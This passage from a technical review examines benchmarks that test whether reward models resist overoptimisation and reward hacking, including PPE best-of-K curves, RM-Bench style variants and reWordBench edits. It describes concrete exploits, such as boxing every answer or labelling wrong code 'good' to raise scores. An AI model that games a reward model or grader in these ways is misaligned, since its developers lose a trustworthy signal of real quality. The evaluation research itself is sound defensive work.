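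*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes rubric criteria that a program can check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes a fixed template less likely to earn a high reward. Neither method adds a penalty that the rubric lacks, so someone still has to decide whether padding or flattery makes a right answer worse. That decision is an opinion, although people can give it more reliably when two answers differ in only one respect.

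## Choosing the best of many responses as a test

A correctness check can grade dozens of responses to the same prompt as easily as two, so a benchmark can imitate best-of-K selection. The reward model scores every response, and the benchmark tests whether the highest-scoring one is correct. PPE, which Frick and colleagues released in October 2024, was the first benchmark to use correctness labels this way to test resistance to hacking. A larger set of responses is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain an exploit.

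### How PPE's response sets were made

For each of four models, Frick and colleagues drew up to 500 random prompts from each of five tests: MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus and IFEval. Two of the models had open weights (Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) and two were commercial (GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku). Each model answered each of its prompts 32 times, and the tests' own checks graded every answer. After filtering, they kept about 128 prompts for each combination of model and test, which gave 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

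All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, so a reward model can't do well just by recognising a stronger model's style. The models also made their mistakes unprompted, whereas some earlier benchmarks inserted errors into good answers. For MBPP-Plus, some models at first wrote almost the same program every time. Frick and colleagues then asked for comments explaining each part of the code, which made the programs longer and more varied.

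They dropped every prompt on which all 32 responses were right or all were wrong, because the reward model's choice could not affect the result. They generally also dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right, which leaves those with 4 to 28 right responses. The lower limit mainly guards against lucky guesses, but it also reduces the effect of a faulty check. If a check accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong when the policy is right half the time, and about 50% are wrong when it is right 1% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that, in practice, accepted answers were wrong more often when the policy had needed more attempts to get one accepted.

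Because of the upper limit, PPE leaves out easy prompts that could expose an exploit. If 31 of 32 responses were right and the reward model gave its highest score to the wrong one, that would be strong evidence of an exploit. A policy in training still meets easy prompts and could learn the exploit from them.

### From 32 responses to a curve

The *best-of-K curve* shows how often the reward model's choice is right as K grows from 1 to 32. For each K, one draws K of the 32 responses at random, keeps the one with the highest score, and averages the result over many draws and all prompts. Gui and colleagues give an exact formula that makes the random draws unnecessary. Sort each prompt's responses by score, and let $c_j$ be the share of prompts on which the response in place $j$, counting from the lowest score, is right. The curve is then

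$$V(K) = \sum_{j=K}^{32} \frac{\binom{j-1}{K-1}}{\binom{32}{K}}\; c_j$$

where the fraction is the chance that the response in place $j$ is the best of the K drawn. The top-scoring response has a chance of K/32, so it determines a sixteenth of the result at K = 2, half of it at K = 16 and all of it at K = 32. Gui and colleagues proved that the curve never has more turning points than the sequence $c_1, \dots, c_{32}$. If the curve falls, then somewhere in the ranking a higher-scoring place is right less often than the one below it.

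Frick and colleagues reduce the curve to three numbers and add two measures of average ranking.

| Measure | Definition | Effect of overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | Highest point of the curve | None once the peak has passed |
| End score | Value of the curve at K = 32 | Lowers it, as ordinary errors do |
| Squared error | Squared gap between the chosen response and the best one available, averaged over all K | Raises it, as ordinary errors do |
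| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random right response scores above a random wrong one, after rescaling each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 | Usually small if exploits are rare |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs ranked correctly, with five pairs of one right and one wrong response per prompt | Small if exploits are rare |

Each response is either right or wrong, so the squared error is the share of draws in which the reward model chose a wrong response when a right one was available. The pairwise version exists because language models acting as judges cannot easily compare 32 answers at once.

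The best sign of overoptimisation is the gap between the maximum and end scores, since none of the five numbers is a clear sign by itself. The gap is zero if the curve never falls. It needs a margin of error, because the maximum can never be below the end score and random variation alone will usually put it slightly above.

### A reward model with 98% accuracy

Suppose that half of a policy's responses are right, 49% are plainly wrong and 1% are exploits. The reward model scores the exploits above everything else and ranks all the other responses perfectly. When a right response is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one is an exploit one time in 50, so pairwise accuracy is 98%.

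In best-of-K selection, the choice is right if the K responses include no exploit and at least one right answer. The chance of drawing no exploit is $0.99^K$. This includes the $0.49^K$ chance that all K responses are plainly wrong, so the chance of a right choice is

$$0.99^K - 0.49^K$$

| K | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 50% | 74% | 93% | 85% | 72.5% | 37% | 0.004% |

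Selection helps a lot at first because it filters out plainly wrong responses. After K = 6, few of those remain, and each extra response mainly adds another chance to select one that exploits the reward model.

A set the size of one of PPE's five tests, with 512 prompts and 32 responses to each, would reveal this problem. It would contain about 164 exploits, spread over about 141 prompts, and the curve would fall by 20 points from its peak. In the pairwise version, the reward model would misrank about 51 of 2,560 pairs, and a reader could not tell from this number alone whether the errors were exploits or ordinary mistakes.

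For comparison, a second reward model has no exploits but is less reliable than the first. It ranks responses perfectly on 68% of prompts and gives random scores on the other 32%.

| | Perfect except for exploits | Random on 32% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 98% | 84% |
| Maximum score | 93% | 84% |
| End score | 72.5% | 84% |
| Squared error | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Maximum minus end score | 20 points | 0 |
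| Right choices at K = 1,000 | 0.004% | 84% |

The first reward model is better for selecting from up to 17 responses, and the second is better for 18 or more. A developer who looked only at pairwise accuracy or the maximum score would choose the first for any purpose.

The first reward model's area under the ROC curve would be close to 98% if its exploits scored only slightly above the right answers. If the exploits scored far higher, rescaling would push every other response to the same prompt close to 0, and the area could fall by about 20 points. But a right answer with an unusually high score would have the same effect, so a low area isn't good evidence of exploits.

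### The curves that fell

On MBPP-Plus, the programming test, many reward models overoptimise within 32 responses in Frick and colleagues' plot. Gui and colleagues reanalysed the same responses with margins of error and found that selection clearly harmed results for four of 13 reward models. The table's figures for K = 32 are approximate because they combine Gui and colleagues' estimates of each fall in score with the scores that Frick and colleagues list.

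| Reward model | K at the peak | Right at the peak | Right at K = 32 | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 59% | 53% | 0.54 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 57% | 49% | 0.51 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 56% | 39% | 0.46 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 1 | 56% | 39% | 0.40 |

A peak at K = 1 means that choosing a program at random would have been better than using the reward model. The maximum score does not show this, because it is then just the accuracy of a random choice. InternLM2-7B's listed score is 56.2%, but its choice from 32 programs is right only about 39% of the time. By contrast, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B reached 81.9%.

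The last column shows where the curve adds information. InternLM2-7B and Starling-RM-7B rank programs worse than chance on average, so their falls are expected. Eurus-RM-7B ranks them slightly better than chance, but choosing by its scores still does harm beyond two samples, because the programs it scores highest are worse than its average ranking suggests. Its curve is the only one of the four that rises and then falls, as in the example with 1% exploits. It falls by 5.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 10.0.

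These falls may be largely due to one of the four models that wrote the programs. *WorldPM* (2025), a paper on training large preference models, measured the correlation between correctness and length in MBPP-Plus pairs. It was −0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku, so that model's correct programs were mostly the shorter ones. For the other three models it was between −0.13 and +0.05. *WorldPM* treated this as a bias in the benchmark and removed Claude 3 Haiku's programs from the test.

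Frick and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They report maximum and end scores for each response-writing model, averaged over the five tests. With InternLM2-7B as the reward model, the gap between the two scores is 10.3 points on Claude 3 Haiku's responses and between 2.7 and 5.2 points on the other models'. Starling-RM-7B and Nemotron-4-340B also have their largest gaps on Claude 3 Haiku's responses. A developer who used these reward models to choose among Claude 3 Haiku's programs would still get worse code. But a large gap on one model's responses is weak evidence that the same reward models would fail on programs from another policy.

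Gui and colleagues' results for the other four PPE tests suggest that falls are rare outside programming. The group also ran a larger test, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each problem in two mathematics sets 256 times and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no curve fell by more than chance could explain. When they saw only the answer, the curve for one of them, a Tulu 3 model, peaked at K = 4 on the harder set and had fallen 6 points by K = 256. The test can therefore detect a fall, though this one came from an unnatural input.

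### Curves and pairwise accuracy in practice

Pairwise accuracy predicts best-of-K results well on PPE, although the example with 1% exploits makes it look useless for this. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, ranked 14 scorers by how often their choice from 32 responses was wrong, and compared that ranking with one by pairwise accuracy. In the median test, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.86, so the two rankings agreed on about 93% of pairs of scorers. Ranking scorers by the correlation between their scores and correctness across all responses predicted best-of-K results less well, with a tau of 0.64.

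Gui and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They asked which measure best predicts when limiting K would improve accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the correctness of the top-scoring eighth of responses had a predictive score of 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy had 0.97. Limiting K would improve accuracy in only 9 of the 130 cases, which is too few to determine which measure is better.

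High pairwise accuracy does not guarantee, however, that a reward model will choose a right response from many. Suppose a prompt has 16 right and 16 wrong responses, and a reward model ranks one wrong response first and everything else correctly. It misranks only 16 of the 256 pairs of right and wrong responses, so its pairwise accuracy is 94%, but its choice from all 32 is wrong. Viola calculated the worst case for each of 70 combinations of scorer and test in PPE, and none of the pairwise accuracies was high enough to rule out a reward model that chooses wrongly on every prompt.

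The two results are compatible if most of the errors reward models make on PPE are ordinary ones spread through the ranking. Pairwise accuracy then predicts best-of-K results because a reward model that generally ranks badly is also bad at choosing the top response. It would fail to predict them if reward models ranked well but had a few severe exploits. PPE shows little sign of this, either because these reward models have few such exploits or because ordinary responses rarely trigger them.

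General weakness is common. Viola compared each scorer with rules that always return the response in the same position, such as the seventh. The order of the responses is arbitrary, so following any one of these rules amounts to choosing at random. The best rule, picked in hindsight, beat the scorer in 30 of the 70 cases. Luck alone would put the best of 32 such rules about four points above the average response, so a scorer had to beat a random choice by roughly that small margin to match it.

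### How selection from 32 compares with training

Frick and colleagues chose to use 32 responses partly to test for overoptimisation. Citing Gao and colleagues, they write that selecting the best response yields "very similar KL-Divergence shifts" to reinforcement learning methods such as PPO. Selecting the best of 32 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats.

The claim could hold for a very short or heavily penalised PPO run, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper cited to support it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold score. A benchmark can't easily match that divergence by adding responses, because each extra nat multiplies the number needed by about 2.7. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses to each prompt.

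A PPO run at 10 nats may exploit a reward model less than selection from 60,000 responses would, because reinforcement learning seems to use much of its KL divergence on changes that do little for the score. The proxy score is therefore a better basis for comparison than KL divergence. If the starting policy's scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 32 responses averages 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. A developer can measure the rise in a trained policy's average score on the same scale. A rise of more than about 2.1 standard deviations means that training has pushed the reward model further than selection from 32 responses does.

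Selecting the best of many responses only partly imitates training, even at equal proxy scores, because training makes successful responses more common and then produces variations on them. Frick and colleagues suggest that developers whose training methods carry a higher risk of overoptimisation look at maximum score, end score and squared error as well as accuracy. This is sensible, but those three measures cover only the first 32 samples.

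### Exploits too rare to appear

If a share $p$ of responses are exploits, the chance that N responses include none is $(1-p)^N$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$. So if N responses contain no exploit, we can be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below about $3/N$. For the 32 responses to one prompt, this limit is about 9%, which rules out very little. For the 16,384 responses of a full PPE test, it is about 1 in 5,500, provided that the exploit is equally likely on every prompt. An exploit that works only on some kinds of question could be much more common on those questions and still be missing from the set.

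An exploit also has to occur often enough to change the curve. Gui and colleagues' margin of error for Eurus-RM-7B was about 4 points either way, so a smaller fall would probably look like chance. At K = 32, an exploit causes a 4-point fall if it appears in about 1 in 800 responses. The following table shows the effect of rarer exploits if the reward model otherwise chose perfectly.

| Exploit rate | Right at K = 32 | Right at K = 1,000 | Right at K = 60,000 |
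|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72.5% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1 in 800 | 96% | 29% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.97% | 99% | 55% |

The last two reward models would look almost perfect on PPE. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a full test would probably contain no exploits. Gui and colleagues' bound on rare flaws implies that no finite set of responses can show that a curve will keep rising beyond the size of the set.

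Larger sets help and are feasible for research. Gui and colleagues' mathematics test had 256 answers per problem, eight times as many as PPE. But collecting 10,000 responses to each of 512 prompts would require generating and checking about 5 million responses, then scoring them all with each new reward model. That is a lot for a routine benchmark, and it would still miss exploits that no starting policy produces within 10,000 attempts.

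### Responses from 2024

Researchers still use the original set. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes it as suitable for both pairwise and best-of-N tests. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses the same 32 responses per prompt and chooses among them with a tournament of comparisons. In September 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still listed PPE's correctness part as 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. *J1* (2025), a paper on training language models as judges, uses only the roughly 12,700 response pairs, which cannot produce a best-of-K curve.

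Pairwise scores have risen since the benchmark's release but remain below 100%. In October 2024, the highest scores that Frick and colleagues listed for a trained reward model were 79% on MATH and 59% on GPQA, both from Athene-RM-70B. In May 2025, a 72-billion-parameter model in *WorldPM* reached 82.5% and 63.4%. These gains are hard to interpret as greater robustness, since the example above shows that a high pairwise score can accompany a steep fall.

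The age of the responses matters for two other reasons. First, Frick and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's contents may leak into training data, and the risk grows the longer the set is public. They point out that anyone can repeat the procedure with a new test that has an answer key. Second, the four models that wrote the responses were small or inexpensive even in 2024. A stronger policy makes fewer and different mistakes, and a reward model that spots a wrong step by Llama-3-8B-Instruct may miss a subtler one.

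Fresh responses from current models would solve this problem, but a more basic one would remain because PPE's responses are not optimised against the reward model under test. When Li and colleagues trained a policy against a Skywork reward model, the policy's chat answers doubled in length over 400 steps. A set of 32 ordinary responses includes only answers that the starting policy would write, so it can't show how the reward model would score the longer answers that come after hundreds of training updates. PPE also uses the same 32 responses to test every reward model, although each has different flaws and would change a policy's answers in different ways. PPE can therefore show that a reward model fails on ordinary responses, but a curve that rises up to K = 32 is much weaker evidence that the reward model will resist reward hacking during training.

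## Which responses a benchmark should contain

PPE takes all 32 of its responses to a prompt from one model. Other response sets can differ in the number of right and wrong responses, in who or what wrote them, in style (mainly length and formatting), and in how similar the right and wrong responses are apart from the error. These choices can change which reward models score highest.

### When length can decide the result

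Most mathematics items in RewardBench pair a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. People often skip steps they can do in their heads. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that the human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. A reward model that scores short solutions higher can therefore get such items right without checking any mathematics.

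Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step. In some sets they also replaced GPT-4's wrong solutions with wrong ones from a mixed pool of models. The table shows how often three reward models ranked the right solution first in each version. The last column shows how often each reward model chose a right answer from 64 generated by MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a policy specialised in mathematics.

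| Reward model | Human vs GPT-4 | Rewritten vs GPT-4 | Rewritten vs mixed pool | Right choices, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% | 20.2% | 50.6% | 26.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 14.8% | 38.8% | 60.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.9% | 52.8% |

On the original pairing, the Oasst model scores far higher than the other two, although it is the least useful of the three for selection. Rewriting the correct solutions cuts its accuracy from 95% to 20%, a drop Kim and colleagues attribute to length bias. ReasonEval-7B scores far below chance on the original pairing, which understates its usefulness. Both pairings with rewritten solutions rank the three models in the same order as best-of-64 selection does.

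The same group had already designed a benchmark, RewardMATH, to avoid this flaw. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. Each item has one right solution and nine wrong ones, which come from a pool of 14 models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model passes an item only if it scores the right solution above all nine wrong ones. *AceMath* (2024) contrasts accuracies above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics items with about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Part of that drop comes from the larger number of wrong solutions, because random scores would pass 50% of the items on RewardBench but only 10% on RewardMATH.

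### Varying style on purpose

*RM-Bench*, also from October 2024, varies the length and formatting of responses in a controlled way. Most of its right and wrong responses come from the same model, GPT-4o. For mathematics and code, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each prompt and used an answer match or unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. For chat, they had errors inserted to create the wrong responses. GPT-4o then wrote two plainer versions of each response, giving a concise, a detailed plain-text and a detailed markdown version of each.

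Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. *Easy accuracy* is measured on the three in which the right response has the richer style, *normal accuracy* on the three in which the styles match, and *hard accuracy* on the three in which the wrong response has the richer style.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
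| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Always prefers the richer style | 100% | about 50% | 0% |
| Always prefers the plainer style | 0% | about 50% | 100% |

The Skywork model had the highest average in the 2024 results, but its hard accuracy was below chance overall and 28.4% on mathematics. A policy trained against it could probably gain reward by presenting wrong solutions more elaborately. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct slightly favors plainer responses.

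The last two rows show that hard accuracy alone is a poor measure of style bias, because a scorer with an extreme preference for plain text gets every hard comparison right. This matters more now that some reward models penalise length, as Fein and colleagues found. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses only the hard comparisons from RM-Bench, although it adds other tests of bias. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is more informative, because it is close to zero only if style has little net effect on the ranking.

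### Measuring how much gain a reward model loses

RewardMATH and RM-Bench each remove a plausible flaw, but removing it doesn't show that their scores predict what happens under optimisation. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 14 public reward models of 1.4 to 20 billion parameters. Nine score a whole solution, and the other five are *process reward models*, which score each step. Kim and colleagues combined the step scores with a geometric mean.

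They first measured how well each reward model selected from up to 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test. To summarise the results they defined a *degree of overoptimisation*,

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $k$ is its largest measured value. The curve $f$ is the gain in true reward from selecting responses with the true reward, and $g$ is the gain from selecting them with the reward model. Both curves are fits of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law, $x(\alpha-\beta x)$. Dividing by the area under $f$ expresses the loss as a share of the available gain. A $\gamma$ of 0 means the reward model selects as well as the true reward, and a value near 1 usually means selecting with the reward model barely raises the true reward.

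Kim and colleagues computed $\gamma$ with two versions of the true reward. One was the score of a gold reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, and the other was whether the answer was correct. With correctness as the true reward and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.42 for the gold reward model to 0.99 for the Oasst model.

Despite its name, $\gamma$ does not specifically detect a rise followed by a fall. Suppose that the gain from perfect selection is $f(x) = x(1-0.2x)$ up to $x = 2.4$, which is about 860 samples. One reward model achieves half of that gain at every point, and another achieves a gain of $x(0.9-0.35x)$. Both have a $\gamma$ of exactly 0.5, but the first ends at its highest gain, 0.62, while the second peaks at 0.58 after about 13 samples and falls to 0.14. A benchmark could therefore predict $\gamma$ perfectly without distinguishing a weak reward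 model from one whose gain falls under heavier optimization.

### Sixteen response sets compared

Measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small response set that predicts $\gamma$. They built 16 benchmark designs from MATH500 problems, scored the 14 reward models on each, and correlated the scores with $\gamma$. The table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores explains. Correctness is the true reward throughout. Except in the row marked as a pair average, a reward model wins an item only if it scores every right response above every wrong one.

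| Right responses | Wrong responses | $r^2$, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | $r^2$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 human | 1 from mixed pool | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 1 from mixed pool | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 3 from mixed pool | 0.92 | 0.74 |
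| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 9 from mixed pool | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer (pair average) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 3 from mixed pool | 3 from mixed pool | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Making the right and wrong responses more alike had the largest effect. With one wrong answer from the mixed pool, replacing the human solution with GPT-4o's rewrite raised $r^2$ from 0.25 to 0.82 for the MetaMATH policy. The rewrite alone was not enough, because comparing it with GPT-4's original wrong answers gave an $r^2$ of only 0.18. Kim and colleagues note that the right and wrong responses in that comparison still differed substantially in length.

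The source of the wrong answers also mattered. When a single model supplied all of them, $r^2$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across the four models tried, so the result depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of model. The mixed pool gave 0.82, and the figure was the same when Kim and colleagues drew a new random sample from it. Adding more wrong answers also helped, but the gains shrank quickly.

Three styles of one wrong answer did far worse than three wrong answers from different models. This is probably because rewording a solution leaves its error in place, so a reward model that misses the error in one version will probably miss it in all three. The answers from different models were almost five times as diverse as the style variants, as measured by text embeddings. The style variants also came from one model, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of rewording. Differences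 in length between styles do not seem to explain the result, since $r^2$ fell from 0.41 to 0.34 when Kim and colleagues kept only the pairs with matching styles from their RM-Bench-like set. Style variants remain useful for testing a reward model for style bias, but they are a poor substitute for answers that contain different mistakes.

The table covers only 14 reward models, so small differences in $r^2$ could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval around an $r^2$ of 0.94 runs from about 0.83 to 0.98, and the interval around 0.82 runs from 0.52 to 0.94. The RewardBench pairing has an $r^2$ of 0.03 with an upper limit of about 0.42, so chance is unlikely to explain its disadvantage.

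### Every pair right, or most pairs right

A set with several right and several wrong responses allows two kinds of score. Strict accuracy requires every right response to outscore every wrong one. The pair average, which Kim and colleagues call the matrix metric, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right response scores higher. With three right and three wrong responses, random scoring averages 5% on strict accuracy and 50% on the pair average. If a reward model misorders only one of the nine pairs, it gets zero for that item under strict accuracy and eight-ninths under the pair average.

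Kim and colleagues' published scores allow a direct comparison on the same six responses per problem, with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy. All four outcomes measure correctness. Gaokao-math is a set of 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams.

| Outcome to predict | Reward models | $r^2$, strict accuracy | $r^2$, pair average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 14 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Best-of-64 on MATH500 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
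| Best-of-64 on Gaokao-math | 14 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| PPO on MATH500 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Strict accuracy suits best-of-n selection because selection keeps only the top-scoring response, so one overrated wrong answer can spoil the result. PPO learns from the scores of all the responses it samples, so a reward model that gets most pairs right still pushes the policy in a useful direction on average. The pair average counts those correct pairs. The Gaokao-math row also shows that using the same 500 problems for both is not the only reason the benchmark predicts $\gamma$ well.

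The last row shows that the design closest to $\gamma$ predicted PPO less well than a design further from it, so Kim and colleagues advise using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark and not as the target when building one. They compare this to Goodhart's law. A simpler explanation is that $\gamma$ comes entirely from best-of-n selection, so a benchmark tuned to $\gamma$ is tuned to only that optimiser.

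The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Without one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, the two PPO figures would be 0.82 and 0.86. The ten trained policies' scores ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%, and each score, based on 500 problems, has a standard error of about 2 points. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and nine reward models, the pair average again predicted PPO better, but only by 0.82 to 0.78.

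A separate experiment suggests that the responses a benchmark should contain depend on the optimiser. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on copies of a dataset with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the true reward for the others. Pairs of a middling response and a poor one best predicted best-of-n results, while pairs of a very good response and a middling one worked better for PPO. They suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model's ranking of the best responses matters more.

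Like Kim and colleagues, they found a benefit from using more responses per prompt, but a much smaller one. Going from two responses per prompt to five raised the rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total of responses, adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. This advantage largely disappeared for PPO when each label required noisy pairwise comparisons on a fixed budget, but a correctness check doesn't need those comparisons.

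The two studies seem to disagree about how much the source of the responses matters. Wen and colleagues found that the rank of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them, and that using only the policy's own responses brought no consistent benefit. Their ten reward models shared one base model and differed only in label noise, so they probably rewarded similar styles. Kim and colleagues' reward models came from different developers, and a response set from a single source can favour some of them over others.

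### Beyond mathematics

Kim and colleagues also built test sets for code and safety with three right and three wrong responses from mixed models, scored by the pair average. They compared nine reward models' benchmark scores with the results of best-of-16 selection from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For code, scores on the new sets predicted the results better than scores on RewardBench or RM-Bench did. For safety, the new set's scores had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the results, but $r^2$ was not significant. RM-Bench's safety scores had a strong negative correlation with the results.

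These checks provide encouraging evidence for code but weak evidence for safety. With nine reward models, a rank correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the safety responses and judged the outcome, so its mistakes could have raised the correlation. Neither check involved training a policy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test larger reward models and policies, so it is unclear whether the same designs would work best for today's much stronger models.

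Malik and colleagues applied similar principles more broadly in RewardBench 2, which covers six domains and draws on 20 models as well as human writers. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, but 102 prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have many right answers. The score on these prompts depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" loses credit, even if it scores both above every wrong answer. This is one of the few benchmark measures that use the size of score gaps, and it tests for a preference that could make a policy's answers less varied without making them more correct.

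Mixing sources does not by itself remove differences in length. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) draws responses from about 30 models, but in its legal analysis items the better responses average 662 in length and the worse ones 446. In its simpler knowledge items, the averages are 450 and 436. A longer legal analysis may well be better, so cutting all responses to the same length could remove real quality. Benchmark designers can instead include a scorer that uses only length, as PPE does, to measure how many items a reward model could get right from length alone.

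## Searching for exploits: edited responses, attacks and training runs

A benchmark of sampled responses reveals only the exploits that appear in those responses, but testers can also search for others. The simplest way is to edit responses and check whether the scores change as they should. A more thorough way is to run an algorithm that alters text until its score rises. The most realistic way is to train a policy against the reward model and examine what the policy learns.

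### Edits that should not change the ranking

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, edited RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench rankings in December 2024. The table shows how ranking accuracy changed for three of them.

| Edit | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B-Reward |
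|---|---|---|---|
| Random social-media handle added | 91% → 91% | 92% → 90% | 89% → 88% |
| Prompt and responses paraphrased | 90% → 76% | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Answer formats of right and wrong mathematics solutions swapped | 93% → 80% | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 96% → 90% | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% |
| Comment "bad" on the right program's lines, "good" on the wrong program's | 96% → 10% | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |
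| The other program's code added at the end, where it never runs | 96% → 47% | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% |

Misleading comments turned a nearly perfect ranking into a nearly reversed one, even though comments have no effect on what a program does. The paraphrases are weaker evidence, because a language model wrote them and may sometimes have changed the meaning. The edits also changed the order of the reward models. Of the seven that score each response separately, the most accurate one on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

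A large drop does not always reveal a flaw that a policy could exploit. A policy would gain nothing by labeling its own correct code "bad", and the test does not compare an incorrect program whose comments praise it with a correct program that has no comments. Other edits change the prompt, which users write and the policy does not control. One 70-billion-parameter judge showed a serious fault of this kind, falling from 91% to 8% on safety items when a role-playing story surrounded the dangerous request.

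The swapped answer formats are closer to what a policy could exploit in training. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the right solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always uses a heading. Swapping the formats lowered the scores of right solutions and raised those of wrong ones, so the box itself was increasing the reward. A policy could gain that reward by boxing every answer, right or wrong.

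Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. If $s$ is the human rating of response $y$, and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of $y$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

On the Chat Hard items, the edits lowered this model's accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 16.6 for a model without the second term. The model with the second term was less accurate on the original items (66.4% against 70.6%), so a developer who looked only at RewardBench would have rejected it. But when each model chose the best of 64 responses, a language-model judge preferred its choices, including 57–58% of the time on pairs of nearly equal length. This is modest evidence, from one pair of reward models, that tests with edited responses measure something useful that ordinary accuracy does not.

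### Answers with a planted flaw

*HARVE* introduced RewardHackBench in June 2026. The benchmark has 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, in 13 subcategories. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two lawyers drafted or revised the good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each one with a single flaw, such as a false authority, a missing reasoning step or a missing caveat, and kept the structure and length almost the same. Law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench's Chat Hard section.

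On a test portion of 967 pairs, eight reward models chose the good answer 67.5% to 84.1% of the time. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B averaged 74%, but scored 100% on one kind of broken reasoning and only 21% on answers stripped of their caveats. Five of the eight models scored below 50% on at least one subcategory, with ten such scores in total. Most subcategories are small, so only two of the ten scores are low enough to rule out chance. These are GRM's 21% and the smallest Skywork model's 34% on a kind of false authority. The largest reward model, with 20 billion parameters, had a lower average than a Skywork model with 3 billion.

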